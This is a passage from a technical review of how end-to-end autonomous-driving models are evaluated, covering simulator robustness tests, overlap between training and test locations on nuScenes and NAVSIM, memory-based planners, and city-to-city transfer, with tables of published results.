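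Testing a model by letting it drive in a town it knows, rather than on recordings, can also mislead developers. In the 2018 results, two of the networks that Codevilla and colleagues trained each succeeded in 92% of drives in Town 1, the training town, so that test gave no reason to prefer either. In the new town, one succeeded in 56% of drives and the other in 8%. The weaker network had been trained without dropout or random image changes, two common ways of discouraging a network from memorising details.

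More training data also helped almost exclusively in the town where it was recorded. As the researchers increased the recordings from 12 minutes to 25 hours, the success rate in that town rose from 44% to 76%, but in the new town it never exceeded 8%.

### Which changes hurt most

The early studies used only two towns and six kinds of weather, too few to show much about the effect of individual conditions. Mallak and Maalouf studied these effects systematically with their five axes. They used VISTA, a simulator that takes recordings of real roads and redraws the view as the car leaves the recorded path. They trained most of their models on rural roads on dry summer days, with other cars present, then changed one, two or three of these conditions in the tests.

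Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds, and the score was the share of runs the car completed. The table gives the average scores by number of changes and the time each model needed for a decision. The convolutional network and the vision transformer, two standard designs for processing images, both completed all their runs in the training conditions. The other three models used a transformer on top of features from an unchanged pretrained backbone.

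| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 41% | 41% | 39% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63% | 56% | 49% | 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO features | 86% | 82% | 85% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP features | 87% | 85% | 89% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 89% | 88% | 90% | 2,355 ms |

For the two models without pretrained features, most of the drop in performance came with the first change. The convolutional network lost 59 points after one change and hardly any more after that. Pretrained features raised the average over all unfamiliar conditions from 57% for the plain transformer to between 84% and 88.5%. Some of this advantage may come from prior exposure, since the pretraining images could well include city streets and night scenes.

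The BLIP-2 model's drawback is that it is slow. A car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in the time the model needs for one decision. It could make only about three decisions in a seven-second run, so the simulator must have been paused while the model computed. Its 90% result therefore measures how good its decisions are when time does not matter. The DINO model is a more realistic candidate, although at 40 milliseconds per decision it is still slightly too slow to make 30 decisions per second.

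A success rate near 90% is also less impressive when each run lasts only seven seconds. A minute of driving contains about nine such runs. If each had an independent 88.5% chance of success, the car would complete the minute only about one time in three. This is only an illustration, because real failures cluster at difficult spots, but these percentages don't measure the reliability of a whole drive.

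Averaged over the models, the success rate fell by about 31% relative to familiar conditions when the roads changed from rural to urban, and by about the same when day changed to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and changing from dry weather to rain by about 7%. The drops for changes of season ranged from about 10% (summer to autumn) to 85% (autumn to spring). The only autumn-trained model that Mallak and Maalouf describe was trained on a single recording, so the 85% drop may be due more to limited training data than to a large difference between the seasons.

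Although both averages were 31%, the BLIP-2 model trained on rural summer days completed 92% of its runs on rural roads at night but only 61% on urban roads by day. Pretrained features had removed nearly all of this model's difficulty with darkness, but a large part of its difficulty with urban roads remained.

Combining two changes did not simply add their losses. Moving to urban roads at night reduced performance by 29% on average, slightly less than either change alone, and Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may help. Moving from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. The BLIP-2 model did better on urban roads in rain (81%) than in dry weather (61%). The dry urban road may just have been more difficult, since VISTA builds its scenes from recordings and scenes with different labels probably also show different stretches of road. This is a likelier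 explanation than rain improving the driving.

This also affects the table's most encouraging result, that models with pretrained features do no worse after three changes than after one. The BLIP-2 model's three-change average covers only three environments. It leaves out urban roads on dry summer days, where the model did worst, although the one- and two-change averages include them. The flat scores therefore do not show that additional changes are harmless.

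Mallak and Maalouf also compared the amount of training data with its variety. Their abstract reports a gain of 11.8 points when the number of training recordings rose from five to fourteen, but the five came from spring and the fourteen from summer. When both sets came from summer, the average over unfamiliar conditions rose by only 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. Five spring recordings gave 45.4%, less than the 51.5% from the single autumn recording. The choice of recordings therefore mattered at least as much as their number, though models trained in different seasons are also tested on somewhat different sets of unfamiliar conditions.

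To test the effect of variety, the researchers added whole environments to the BLIP-2 model's training data. When they added rural nights to rural days, success on urban roads by day rose from 61% to 70%, even though the training data still contained no urban roads. Chance could account for part of that gain, since there were only about 100 runs per environment. Adding urban days as well raised success on urban roads in the rain from about 80% to 93%. On urban roads with animals, success reached 88%, compared with 64% for the model trained on rural days alone. Success in the original rural conditions fell only from 100% to 99%. As in the CARLA results, one kind of variety in the training data mostly helps a model handle that same kind of change, so a developer who wants a model to cope with new towns needs recordings from several towns.

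A model trained only on snowy winter roads had an especially high success rate of 98% after one change. After two changes, its success rate was 49%, about the same as that of a model trained on the same number of summer recordings. We can't conclude from the 98% that winter training is better, because the environments one change away from snowy winter differ from those one change away from dry summer. Training on snowy recordings may well make a network depend less on lane markings and colour.

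### The same road with something new on it

Unlike these tests, which changed the surroundings, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) keeps the surroundings fixed and changes what the car meets on the road. It has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, averaging about 220 metres. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road with the same traffic. One contains ordinary driving or a standard CARLA situation, such as a parked car or a pedestrian crossing the road. The other contains a single change that standard CARLA training does not cover, such as an animal in place of the pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign.

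There are 17 classes of change. Some require the car to steer around an unfamiliar object, and others to brake for one. Some call for behaviour that is rare in CARLA data, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. In the remaining classes the right response is to do nothing, because the new object is out of the way. The researchers tested seven learned models, as well as a rule-based expert program. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

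| Model | Input | Familiar situation | Changed situation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and laser | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
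| Rule-based expert | exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by 15 percentage points on average, or 22.8% in relative terms. PlanT 2.0, the best learned model in familiar situations, did worse than TransFuser++ in the changed ones. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, had the second-largest relative drop, so the benefit of pretraining that Mallak and Maalouf found for new scenery did not extend to these situations.

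The expert's 95.3% shows that a car can complete the changed routes, so the other models did not fail because the tasks were impossible. But Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules specifically to handle the new situations, and the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. Its result is therefore not evidence that hand-written rules would cope with situations their programmer had not anticipated.

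The researchers looked more closely at the four strongest learned models, using a score that combines success rate with driving score. It fell by only 7% on average when the car had to brake for something unfamiliar, and by about 4% when it had to ignore something irrelevant. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle and by 54% when it had to behave in an unfamiliar way.

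The fully blocked road belongs to this last group. Trucks, vans or hay bales cover all lanes, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT 2.0 lost about 70% of its score here, despite receiving the exact position of every obstacle. TransFuser++ lost the least, 27%, but it sometimes detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive on at full speed. So better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The models' CARLA training had included only obstacles that a car could get past.

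In another test, a large wall stood across the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from near 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, although it had a laser sensor as well as cameras, and the laser measures distance regardless of what is printed on a surface. Few drivers will ever meet a painted wall, so the test does little to predict accidents, but it shows that the model failed to stop even when its laser data should have been enough to detect the wall.

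The tests with roadworks are closer to everyday driving. TransFuser++'s score dropped from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site. PlanT 2.0's score dropped from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the large sign standing. Apparently each model had learned to change lanes in response to a particular piece of equipment always present at CARLA's construction sites, rather than to the blocked lane. This is the same kind of causal confusion as steering by the barn, and it remained hidden as long as the test sites looked like the training sites.

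The models handled some changes well. Models that failed to recognise a pig or a crocodile as an obstacle often braked for deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a pedestrian's. Stickers or snow on a stop sign did not affect three of the four models. The models had evidently generalised beyond the exact appearance of CARLA's objects, but only to objects of similar shape and size that called for a familiar response.

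The paired routes help answer the question of prior exposure because the road is the same in both runs. CARLA reserves this map for validation, so "familiar" describes the situation and does not imply that a model had trained on that street. But completing a route without trouble is stronger evidence that a model can handle the road than having the street in its training data, and the models often failed on the same stretch once an unfamiliar object stood there. More exposure to the road could not have helped a model predict that hay bales would be lying across it.

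The winter bend described at the beginning of this report had a closed lane and a row of cones. A developer could have recorded that bend every day for the previous year and still have no evidence of how the car would respond to the cones and the closed lane. That evidence has to come from tests with many kinds of obstruction, and it matters little whether they take place at the same bend.

### What simulators can isolate and what they leave open

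Only a simulator makes comparisons like these practical. To repeat the Fail2Drive experiment on a public road, someone would have to recreate the same traffic twice and put a wall across the street for the second run. A simulator can also show what caused a failure. If a model gets past a construction site with cones but crashes when only the cones are removed, it must have been relying on them. One such case is enough to refute a claim that the model recognises blocked lanes in general.

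Simulator results are hard to turn into an estimate of safety on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose situations because they were rare and likely to be difficult, so the 22.8% loss on those routes doesn't measure how often a car would meet anything comparable in a year of driving. In the tests of 2017 to 2019, the only new town was Town 2, so repeated drives still tested just one unfamiliar town. The factor labels are also coarse, as Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge. "Night" could mean a lit high street or an unlit lane.

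Liang and colleagues also tested their network, trained on simulated images in CARLA, on recordings from a real car. Without further training, its average steering error was 2.4 times that of a network with NVIDIA's design. After further training on the real recordings, the error fell to 1.17, compared with 1.19 for the same network without any experience in CARLA. Experience in CARLA therefore reduced the error by less than 2%, and the 2018 study found steering error to be a weak predictor of driving performance. Liang and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a sign that skills learned in CARLA transfer easily.

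Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation, arguing that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. That is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA, since one that crashes into unfamiliar objects in its training environment is unlikely to do better elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for a model trained on real recordings. For such a model, CARLA's graphics would themselves be a distribution shift, and could cause failures unrelated to hay bales or missing cones.

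## Tests on recorded drives: how much of the score is memory of the place

Tests on recorded drives use images from real cameras on real streets, so they avoid the problem of artificial graphics. But companies that collect driving data send their cars through the same few districts repeatedly, and researchers then split the recordings into a training set and a test set. Most test streets therefore also appear in the training set, and part of a good score may come from the model having learned those streets.

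### How training streets end up in the test set

Researchers first measured this problem in online mapping, where a network uses the car's current sensor data to draw a small map of the lanes, kerbs and crossings around it. The aim is to drive without a stored map, for instance where the stored map is out of date. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, found that over 84% of locations overlap between the training and validation sets of nuScenes, and 54% in Argoverse 2, another common dataset.

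The overlap is a side effect of how nuScenes was divided. The dataset consists of about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, covering some five square kilometres. Its makers intended it mainly for object detection and assigned whole drives to either training or testing. This sensibly keeps near-identical neighbouring frames from being split between the two sets. It is also reasonably fair for object detection, because each drive has different cars and pedestrians. But the kerbs are the same on every drive, so a mapping network can learn to recognise a street and reproduce its map.

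Yuan and colleagues retrained three mapping networks on a split with little overlap between training and test locations. The usual score in this field is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when predicted lines lie close to the true ones. The team's own network fell from 62.9 to 33.9, and an earlier one, MapTR, fell from 48.7 to 20.9. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) made new geographic splits in which almost no test location appears in the training data. The best camera-based network in their comparison fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes. It fell less on Argoverse 2, from 65.3 to 55.2. Argoverse 2 covers a larger area, in six cities, and its original split has less overlap.

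These drops don't measure memory alone, because a new split changes the test streets as well as the training data, and the new streets may be harder. Two other results from Lilja and colleagues point more directly to memory. A network trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that was hidden in every camera image. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives also raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where training and test streets overlap, but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic split.

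Mapping researchers have partly changed their practice. *PredMapNet* (2026) and *MapLightning* (2026) both report results on Yuan and colleagues' split alongside the original one. The choice of split also affects comparisons between methods. On nuScenes, MapLightning leads an earlier network, MapTracker, by 1.6 points on the original split and 5.5 on Yuan and colleagues' split.

A memorised map helps a mapping network because the network's output is a map, but it isn't obvious that knowing the street would help a driving model, which outputs only a path.

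### Good scores from speed and command alone

On nuScenes, it was hard even to tell whether a driving model used its cameras. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built the camera-free network mentioned earlier. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The positions the network planned for the next three seconds were on average 0.29 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based model in the comparison.

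The command itself contained part of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left during the next three seconds. They called their network an impractical toy and attributed its success to flaws in the benchmark.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them. Their network received only speed, acceleration, heading data and the command, and still had an average error of 0.35 metres. They then gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD's plans evidently depended far more on the speed reading than on the cameras.

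Li and colleagues counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, and found a difference that the average distance had not shown. The network without cameras planned such a path in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD, a camera-based model.

NAVSIM's filtering and scoring rules partly close this loophole. A network with only speed, acceleration and command scored 65.6 in the *NAVSIM* paper, while the camera-based models of the time scored about 84. Scores have since risen above the human drivers' 94.8. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer++*, report 95.5. (A planner can beat the humans because the score compares progress with that of a rule-based planner, which made more progress than they did.)

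Xiong and colleagues trained a driving system without human demonstrations. They first trained a policy against copies of itself in a simulator, then trained a camera-based model to reproduce that policy's plans. But the simulator used the maps of nuPlan, the dataset from which NAVSIM takes its scenes, so the system may still have been exposed to the test streets during training.

### The same scenes, with and without an earlier drive

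Poh and colleagues, who counted the overlapping NAVSIM scenes discussed earlier, also measured how much this overlap adds to driving scores. They divided each of NAVSIM's four cities (Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore) into regions and assigned every region entirely to training, validation or testing. In NAVSIMv1, the first version of the benchmark, this reduced the share of test scenes within four metres of a training scene from 89.6% to 0.2%. Each set still included all four cities, as well as junctions, roundabouts and drop-off zones.

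They trained four models on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and laser data, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, use only cameras. The fourth was a version of Li and colleagues' network without sensors, which receives the car's own motion but cannot recognise a street.

Testing each version only on its own split's test set would have made the problem easy to miss. DiffusionDrive scored 2.1 points lower on the geographic split than on the original and LTF scored 0.3 lower, while the network without sensors scored 2.3 higher. The two test sets contain different streets and different shares of the four cities, so one may be easier than the other. Poh and colleagues therefore compared both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The version from the original split had often trained on another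 drive past the same place, and the version from the geographic split had not.

| Model | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| No sensors | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

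The network without sensors lost 1.5 points even though it cannot recognise a place, so the two training sets must differ in other ways too. If those differences lowered the other models' scores by about as much, familiarity with the streets accounts for roughly 2 to 4.5 points.

The last two columns are better evidence, because they separate the scenes by whether a training drive from the original split had passed within five metres in roughly the same direction. With the geographic training set, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points lower at the 6,769 scenes where such a drive had passed and 0.7 lower at the other 1,172, a loss small enough to be chance. If the geographic training set were worse in general, scores would have dropped in both groups. LTF did better with the geographic training set at places new to both versions, but this result came from about ten drives by one car in Singapore,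 and that training set happens to contain more of Singapore.

Most of the scenes without an earlier drive are in Singapore, so the two columns could partly reflect a difference between cities. Poh and colleagues checked this by comparing scenes within each city. In Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive lost 5 to 13 more points in scenes where a training drive had passed. Las Vegas had too few unvisited scenes for a useful comparison. DrivoR showed the effect clearly in Singapore and Pittsburgh but not in Boston, and the researchers trained it only once on each split. They trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each split, and the score dropped in every pairing of the runs.

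Poh and colleagues also looked at scenes that only the original version of DiffusionDrive had trained on. Its advantage there was about seven points, practically the same as at places it had trained on from a different drive. Putting each drive entirely in either the training or the test set, as NAVSIM's original split does, therefore leaves most of this advantage in place.

Most of the loss came from scenes that scored zero. The share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. On their other scenes, both models lost less than 1.5 points. A zero doesn't always mean a crash. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, the geographic versions of two models planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left, which took the car just outside the drivable area and reduced the score from 98 to 0. About half of DrivoR's loss came from departures from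 the drivable area of less than half a metre. For DiffusionDrive, the largest part came from departures of more than half a metre, which are harder to dismiss.

### Road that no camera sees

DiffusionDrive and LTF are also trained to map their surroundings, so their maps can be checked directly for memorised streets. About 65% of the area they have to map is outside the camera images or hidden behind something. Both models use only current sensor data, so they can't fill in that part from data recorded a few seconds earlier.

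Poh and colleagues scored the predicted road against the true one by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover together. DiffusionDrive trained on the original split scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on hidden road. That model also drew the centre lines of lanes slightly better where no camera could see them. After training on the geographic split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.54 on visible road and 0.48 on hidden road. Roads tend to continue, so a network can clearly guess a good deal of hidden road from what it sees. But guessing works less well than seeing, and on the original split the scores for visible and hidden road hardly differed.

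Learning to copy human paths is apparently enough to make a network learn places, even without the mapping exercise. Poh and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF without the exercise, once per split. If the exercise had taught the models to memorise streets, removing it should have shrunk the loss in driving score, but DiffusionDrive's loss stayed at about 5.5 points and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a mapping exercise, still lost 3.4.

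One of the paper's examples, from Boston, shows how training on the same place can help. The car has to cross a wide junction without lane markings, where every training drive took the same path. When trained on the original split, both models followed that path and scored 90. When trained on the geographic split, LTF turned right and went outside the drivable area, while DiffusionDrive drifted to the left and scored 84.

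The effects on nuScenes are larger but harder to interpret. SparseDrive, a model that maps, detects objects and plans, scored 59% lower on mapping under a geographic split. Its average planning error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. But each version was tested on its own split, so the test streets differed as well as the training data. Its object detection score also fell by about a fifth. If overlap matters little for detection, as Yuan and colleagues suggest it might, the new test scenes were probably harder or the training data less suitable, so not all of the planning loss can be due to memory.

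### Memories in place of cameras

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the planner's camera images of the test scene with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. If the score hardly changes, a model can do well on the benchmark without seeing the current traffic.

Their system, MemoryDrivoR, is based on DrivoR. In the normal version, one network condenses the camera images into 64 sets of numbers, and a planner uses these to propose several paths and choose the best. MemoryDrivoR works as follows:

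1. The image network processes every training scene, and the system stores the result with the car's position and heading.
2. In a test scene, the system looks up as many as ten stored results from within 20 metres, taking at most one from each drive.
3. A further small network condenses each memory and adds where its camera stood relative to the car.
4. The planner, after some retraining, chooses a path from these memories and the car's speed, acceleration and command.

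Most of the memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show where a crossing is and perhaps that the street is often busy, but not whether somebody is on the crossing now. The table compares this system with the normal one and with a planner that receives neither images nor memories.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1, PDMS | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
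| NAVSIMv2, extended PDMS | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine closed loop, PDMS | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with extra road users, PDMS | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIMv1, the planner lost only 2.6 points with no view of the scene. It scored 89.8 with only one memory. With a detailed lane map instead of memories, it scored 86.6, so the memories contained useful information beyond the lane layout, possibly how busy a street usually is.

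Surprisingly, the system rarely collided with traffic it could not see. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to the planner receiving the car's starting speed and acceleration. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, that input, combined with the planner's memory of a crossing ahead, can lead it to keep braking. The system also drives more cautiously than normal DrivoR, so it encounters fewer other road users in the four seconds that are scored. Its only substantial loss was in progress along the route.

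Neither advantage lasts on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Every route starts from a standstill, so the initial speed carries no information, and the car has to drive much further than it can in four seconds. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes, including all five in which another car joins a motorway in front of it, because it was enough to slow down before the slip road every time. It succeeded on 3% of routes with pedestrians or cyclists, compared with 37% for the version with cameras. That version is itself weak on Bench2Drive, where the best camera-based model in the comparison, SimLingo, succeeds on 67% of routes. A stronger planner with cameras would probably have shown a larger difference.

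RealEngine is a simulator that re-creates NAVSIM scenes in realistic images and lets the model drive in closed loop. In 21 of its tests, it inserts road users who were not in the recording. MemoryDrivoR scored about half as much as the camera version in these tests. The sample is small, but collisions caused most of the loss, as one would expect of a system that cannot see the inserted road users.

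A benchmark can have long episodes and still be undemanding. Episodes on HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, last up to 56 seconds, but the memory system scored 32.2, close to the camera version's 36.4. Löwens and colleagues think the scores are close because the scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

These results show that an ordinary camera model's NAVSIM score would barely drop if the model ignored traffic, but not that such models do ignore it. Löwens and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that cameras matter less on real roads.

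### Why the two Pittsburgh experiments disagree

Löwens and colleagues also tested whether normal DrivoR owes its scores to places it has memorised. They trained it without scenes from Pittsburgh, then scored it on scenes from that city. On Bench2Drive, they did the same with two simulated towns. Neither score fell, so they think memorised locations are unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's results. Poh and colleagues later repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF, and found large drops in score.

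| Experiment | Model | Test scenes | Trained with the place | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löwens and colleagues | DrivoR | Pittsburgh, NAVSIMv2, recorded and re-rendered | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Löwens and colleagues | DrivoR | Town11 and Town13, success rate | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| Poh and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | Pittsburgh, NAVSIMv1, recorded | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| Poh and colleagues | LTF | Pittsburgh, NAVSIMv1, recorded | 79.4 | 68.8 |
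| Poh and colleagues | No sensors | Pittsburgh, NAVSIMv1, recorded | 55.4 | 52.1 |
| Poh and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | Pittsburgh, NAVSIMv2, recorded only | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| Poh and colleagues | LTF | Pittsburgh, NAVSIMv2, recorded only | 62.3 | 46.4 |

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. DrivoR may memorise less than the other two models, and it lost the least on the geographic split. But on that split's Pittsburgh scenes, it lost 9.1 points where a training drive had passed and 1.4 elsewhere, even though it had still trained on other parts of the city. That comparison comes from a single training run per split.

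The test scenes differ too. Löwens and colleagues scored both stages of NAVSIMv2 together, while Poh and colleagues used only the first, which consists of recorded scenes. In the second stage, the model receives artificial images of the same streets as seen from a car shifted or turned away from the recorded path. A memorised path may be less useful from such a position, since no earlier driver started there. Poh and colleagues found losses of 19 and 16 points in the first stage, so the recorded Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIMv2 can reveal a dependence on place, at least in DiffusionDrive and LTF.

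Third, the two experiments are scored differently. In Löwens and colleagues' experiment, the other road users react to the car, whereas in Poh and colleagues' they repeat their recorded movements. Löwens and colleagues also report only one combined figure for the two stages, so a gain in the second could hide a loss in the first.

Chance may also have played a part. NAVSIMv2 contains only 174 recorded first-stage scenes from Pittsburgh, taken from 19 drives. DrivoR's score rose by 3.7 points when the researchers removed Pittsburgh from its training data. This is unlikely to have improved the model's driving there, so random variation between training runs may well be about this large. The simulated towns account for about 55 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, and the gain there is roughly two routes. With so few routes, a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. The model also still trained in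 ten other towns, whereas the early CARLA networks trained in only one.

Poh and colleagues' figure of 11 points is also an imperfect measure of memory. A model that has never trained in Pittsburgh has seen neither the test streets nor the features that Pittsburgh's streets share, so some of the 11 points may reflect the difficulty of transferring to an unfamiliar kind of city. The geographic split avoids this problem because it keeps part of every city in the training data.

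An experiment to settle this would use DrivoR and LTF, since DiffusionDrive needs laser data that the artificial scenes lack. It would train each model several times on each of three datasets: everything, everything except the test streets, and everything except Pittsburgh. It would then score every version on the same Pittsburgh scenes, both as recorded and from shifted positions, and report the two scores separately. If DrivoR lost points only on the recorded scenes, both teams' results would hold, and memorised places would help mainly along the paths that earlier drivers took. If it lost nothing on either kind, its loss on the geographic split would look like chance variation in one training run. If it lost points on both, that would mean Löwens and colleagues' experiment had missed the effect.

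The two papers' main findings are compatible whatever the outcome. A model can score well on NAVSIM without using the current traffic, and models with cameras score better where they have driven before. A geographic split removes only the advantage of having driven in the test area before. As Löwens and colleagues point out, a model on a street it has never seen could still read the layout from its cameras, ignore the traffic and score well.

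### When the road or the traffic changes

A memorised layout is useful while the road stays the same. A model can use it, as a human commuter would, to work out where the lane continues behind a parked lorry or which way to cross a junction without markings. But NAVSIM gives little indication of what a model does when its memory is out of date, because on an unchanged road a model that follows its memory can score as well as one that relies on the kerb it can see.

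Poh and colleagues did find a hint that models can repeat what they learned about a place despite what the cameras show. It comes from scenes where the cameras show drivable ground that the official map wrongly leaves out. Models trained on the geographic split drew that ground, while those trained on the original split, which had prior exposure to the places, left it out as the map does. This happened in the drawn maps, and Poh and colleagues note that a model can drive well with a poor map, so it doesn't prove that a car would follow an outdated path. But the same tendency would be a problem on the winter bend with the closed lane. To test this properly, researchers would need streets that were rebuilt or closed between the training drive and the test drive.

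Memory of a place contains even less about who will be on the road. In RealEngine's tests with extra road users, MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1, below both the planner with neither cameras nor memories (39.2) and a baseline that held the car's speed and direction (36.3). A likely reason for the lower score with memories is that the blind planner drives further when it has information about where the road goes. On NAVSIMv1, memories raised its progress score from 63 to 86. Driving further is an improvement on an empty road, but if there is an unexpected car in the lane, the planner hits it sooner.

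## City-to-city transfer and what reduces the loss

A geographic split leaves part of every city in the training data, but a company entering a new city may have no recordings from there. Researchers simulate this by training a model in one city and testing it in another. Many of these experiments use Boston and Singapore, the two cities in nuScenes.

### From Boston to Singapore

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained SparseDrive only on the Boston recordings, which make up 55.8% of the nuScenes training set, and tested it on recordings from three districts of Singapore. The last two columns of the table give the results with test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model during the drive and is described below.

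| Test area | Path error | Collision rate | Path error, adapted | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |

Without adaptation, the path error was between 74% and 116% higher in Singapore than in Boston. The collision rate rose too, but it's risky to calculate ratios from such small numbers. nuScenes has about 6,000 validation samples in both cities together, and 0.01% of that is less than one sample. (The rate can be this low because it is an average over three time horizons.)

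Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so this experiment changes both the streets and the side of the road. A model that has learned to keep right may plan a path into oncoming traffic even if it detects the road perfectly. nuScenes has no second city with right-hand traffic, so the figures don't show how much of the loss comes from the change of side. But traffic drives on the left in all three Singapore districts, so this change alone can't explain why the collision rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown.

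The Singapore streets might also be harder for any model. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) partly checked this in *RoCA* by testing SparseDrive in both directions and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on recordings from the new city. RoCA is their own method for reducing the loss.

| SparseDrive training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| First city only | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 1.01 m, 0.24% |
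| Fine-tuned on the new city | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |
| RoCA, first city only | 0.79 m, 0.15% | 0.89 m, 0.16% |
| RoCA, new city's images without human paths | 0.71 m, 0.13% | 0.69 m, 0.12% |
| RoCA, new city's images with human paths | 0.49 m, 0.10% | 0.51 m, 0.10% |

Fine-tuning reduced the path error by about 0.35 metres in both directions, and the fine-tuned model did better in Singapore than in Boston. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than from difficult streets. Some of the gain may come from memorising particular streets, since training and validation locations in nuScenes overlap heavily. SparseDrive also receives the car's own motion as input, which on nuScenes is enough for a small path error even without cameras, so a model that relied on its images might lose more in a new city.

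Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a much larger loss with a planner called LAW. They compared a backbone pretrained on labelled photographs with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels, for instance by predicting hidden parts. These are the average path errors for three of the backbones:

| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
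|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 0.60 m | 5.86 m | 0.87 m | 1.11 m |
| Self-supervised, square driving images | 0.61 m | 4.05 m | 0.71 m | 0.64 m |
| Self-supervised, wide driving images | 0.79 m | 0.95 m | 2.50 m | 3.50 m |

With the labelled-photograph backbone, the error rose almost tenfold from Boston to Singapore, but only by 28% in the other direction. The wide-image backbone cut the Boston-to-Singapore increase to 20%, which is the paper's main result in favour of self-supervised pretraining. But the pretraining images came from nuScenes, which covers both cities, so this backbone had already processed images of Singapore. Also, with this backbone, the planner trained in Boston did far better in Singapore than the planner trained there. Training on local recordings should not make a planner worse, so the training was probably unstable, and the 20% may partly reflect chance.

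The ratio of new-city error to home-city error can make a poor model look robust. A model with the DINOv2 backbone had a ratio of only 1.03 when trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, because its error was already 3.69 metres in Singapore.

### More varied training data

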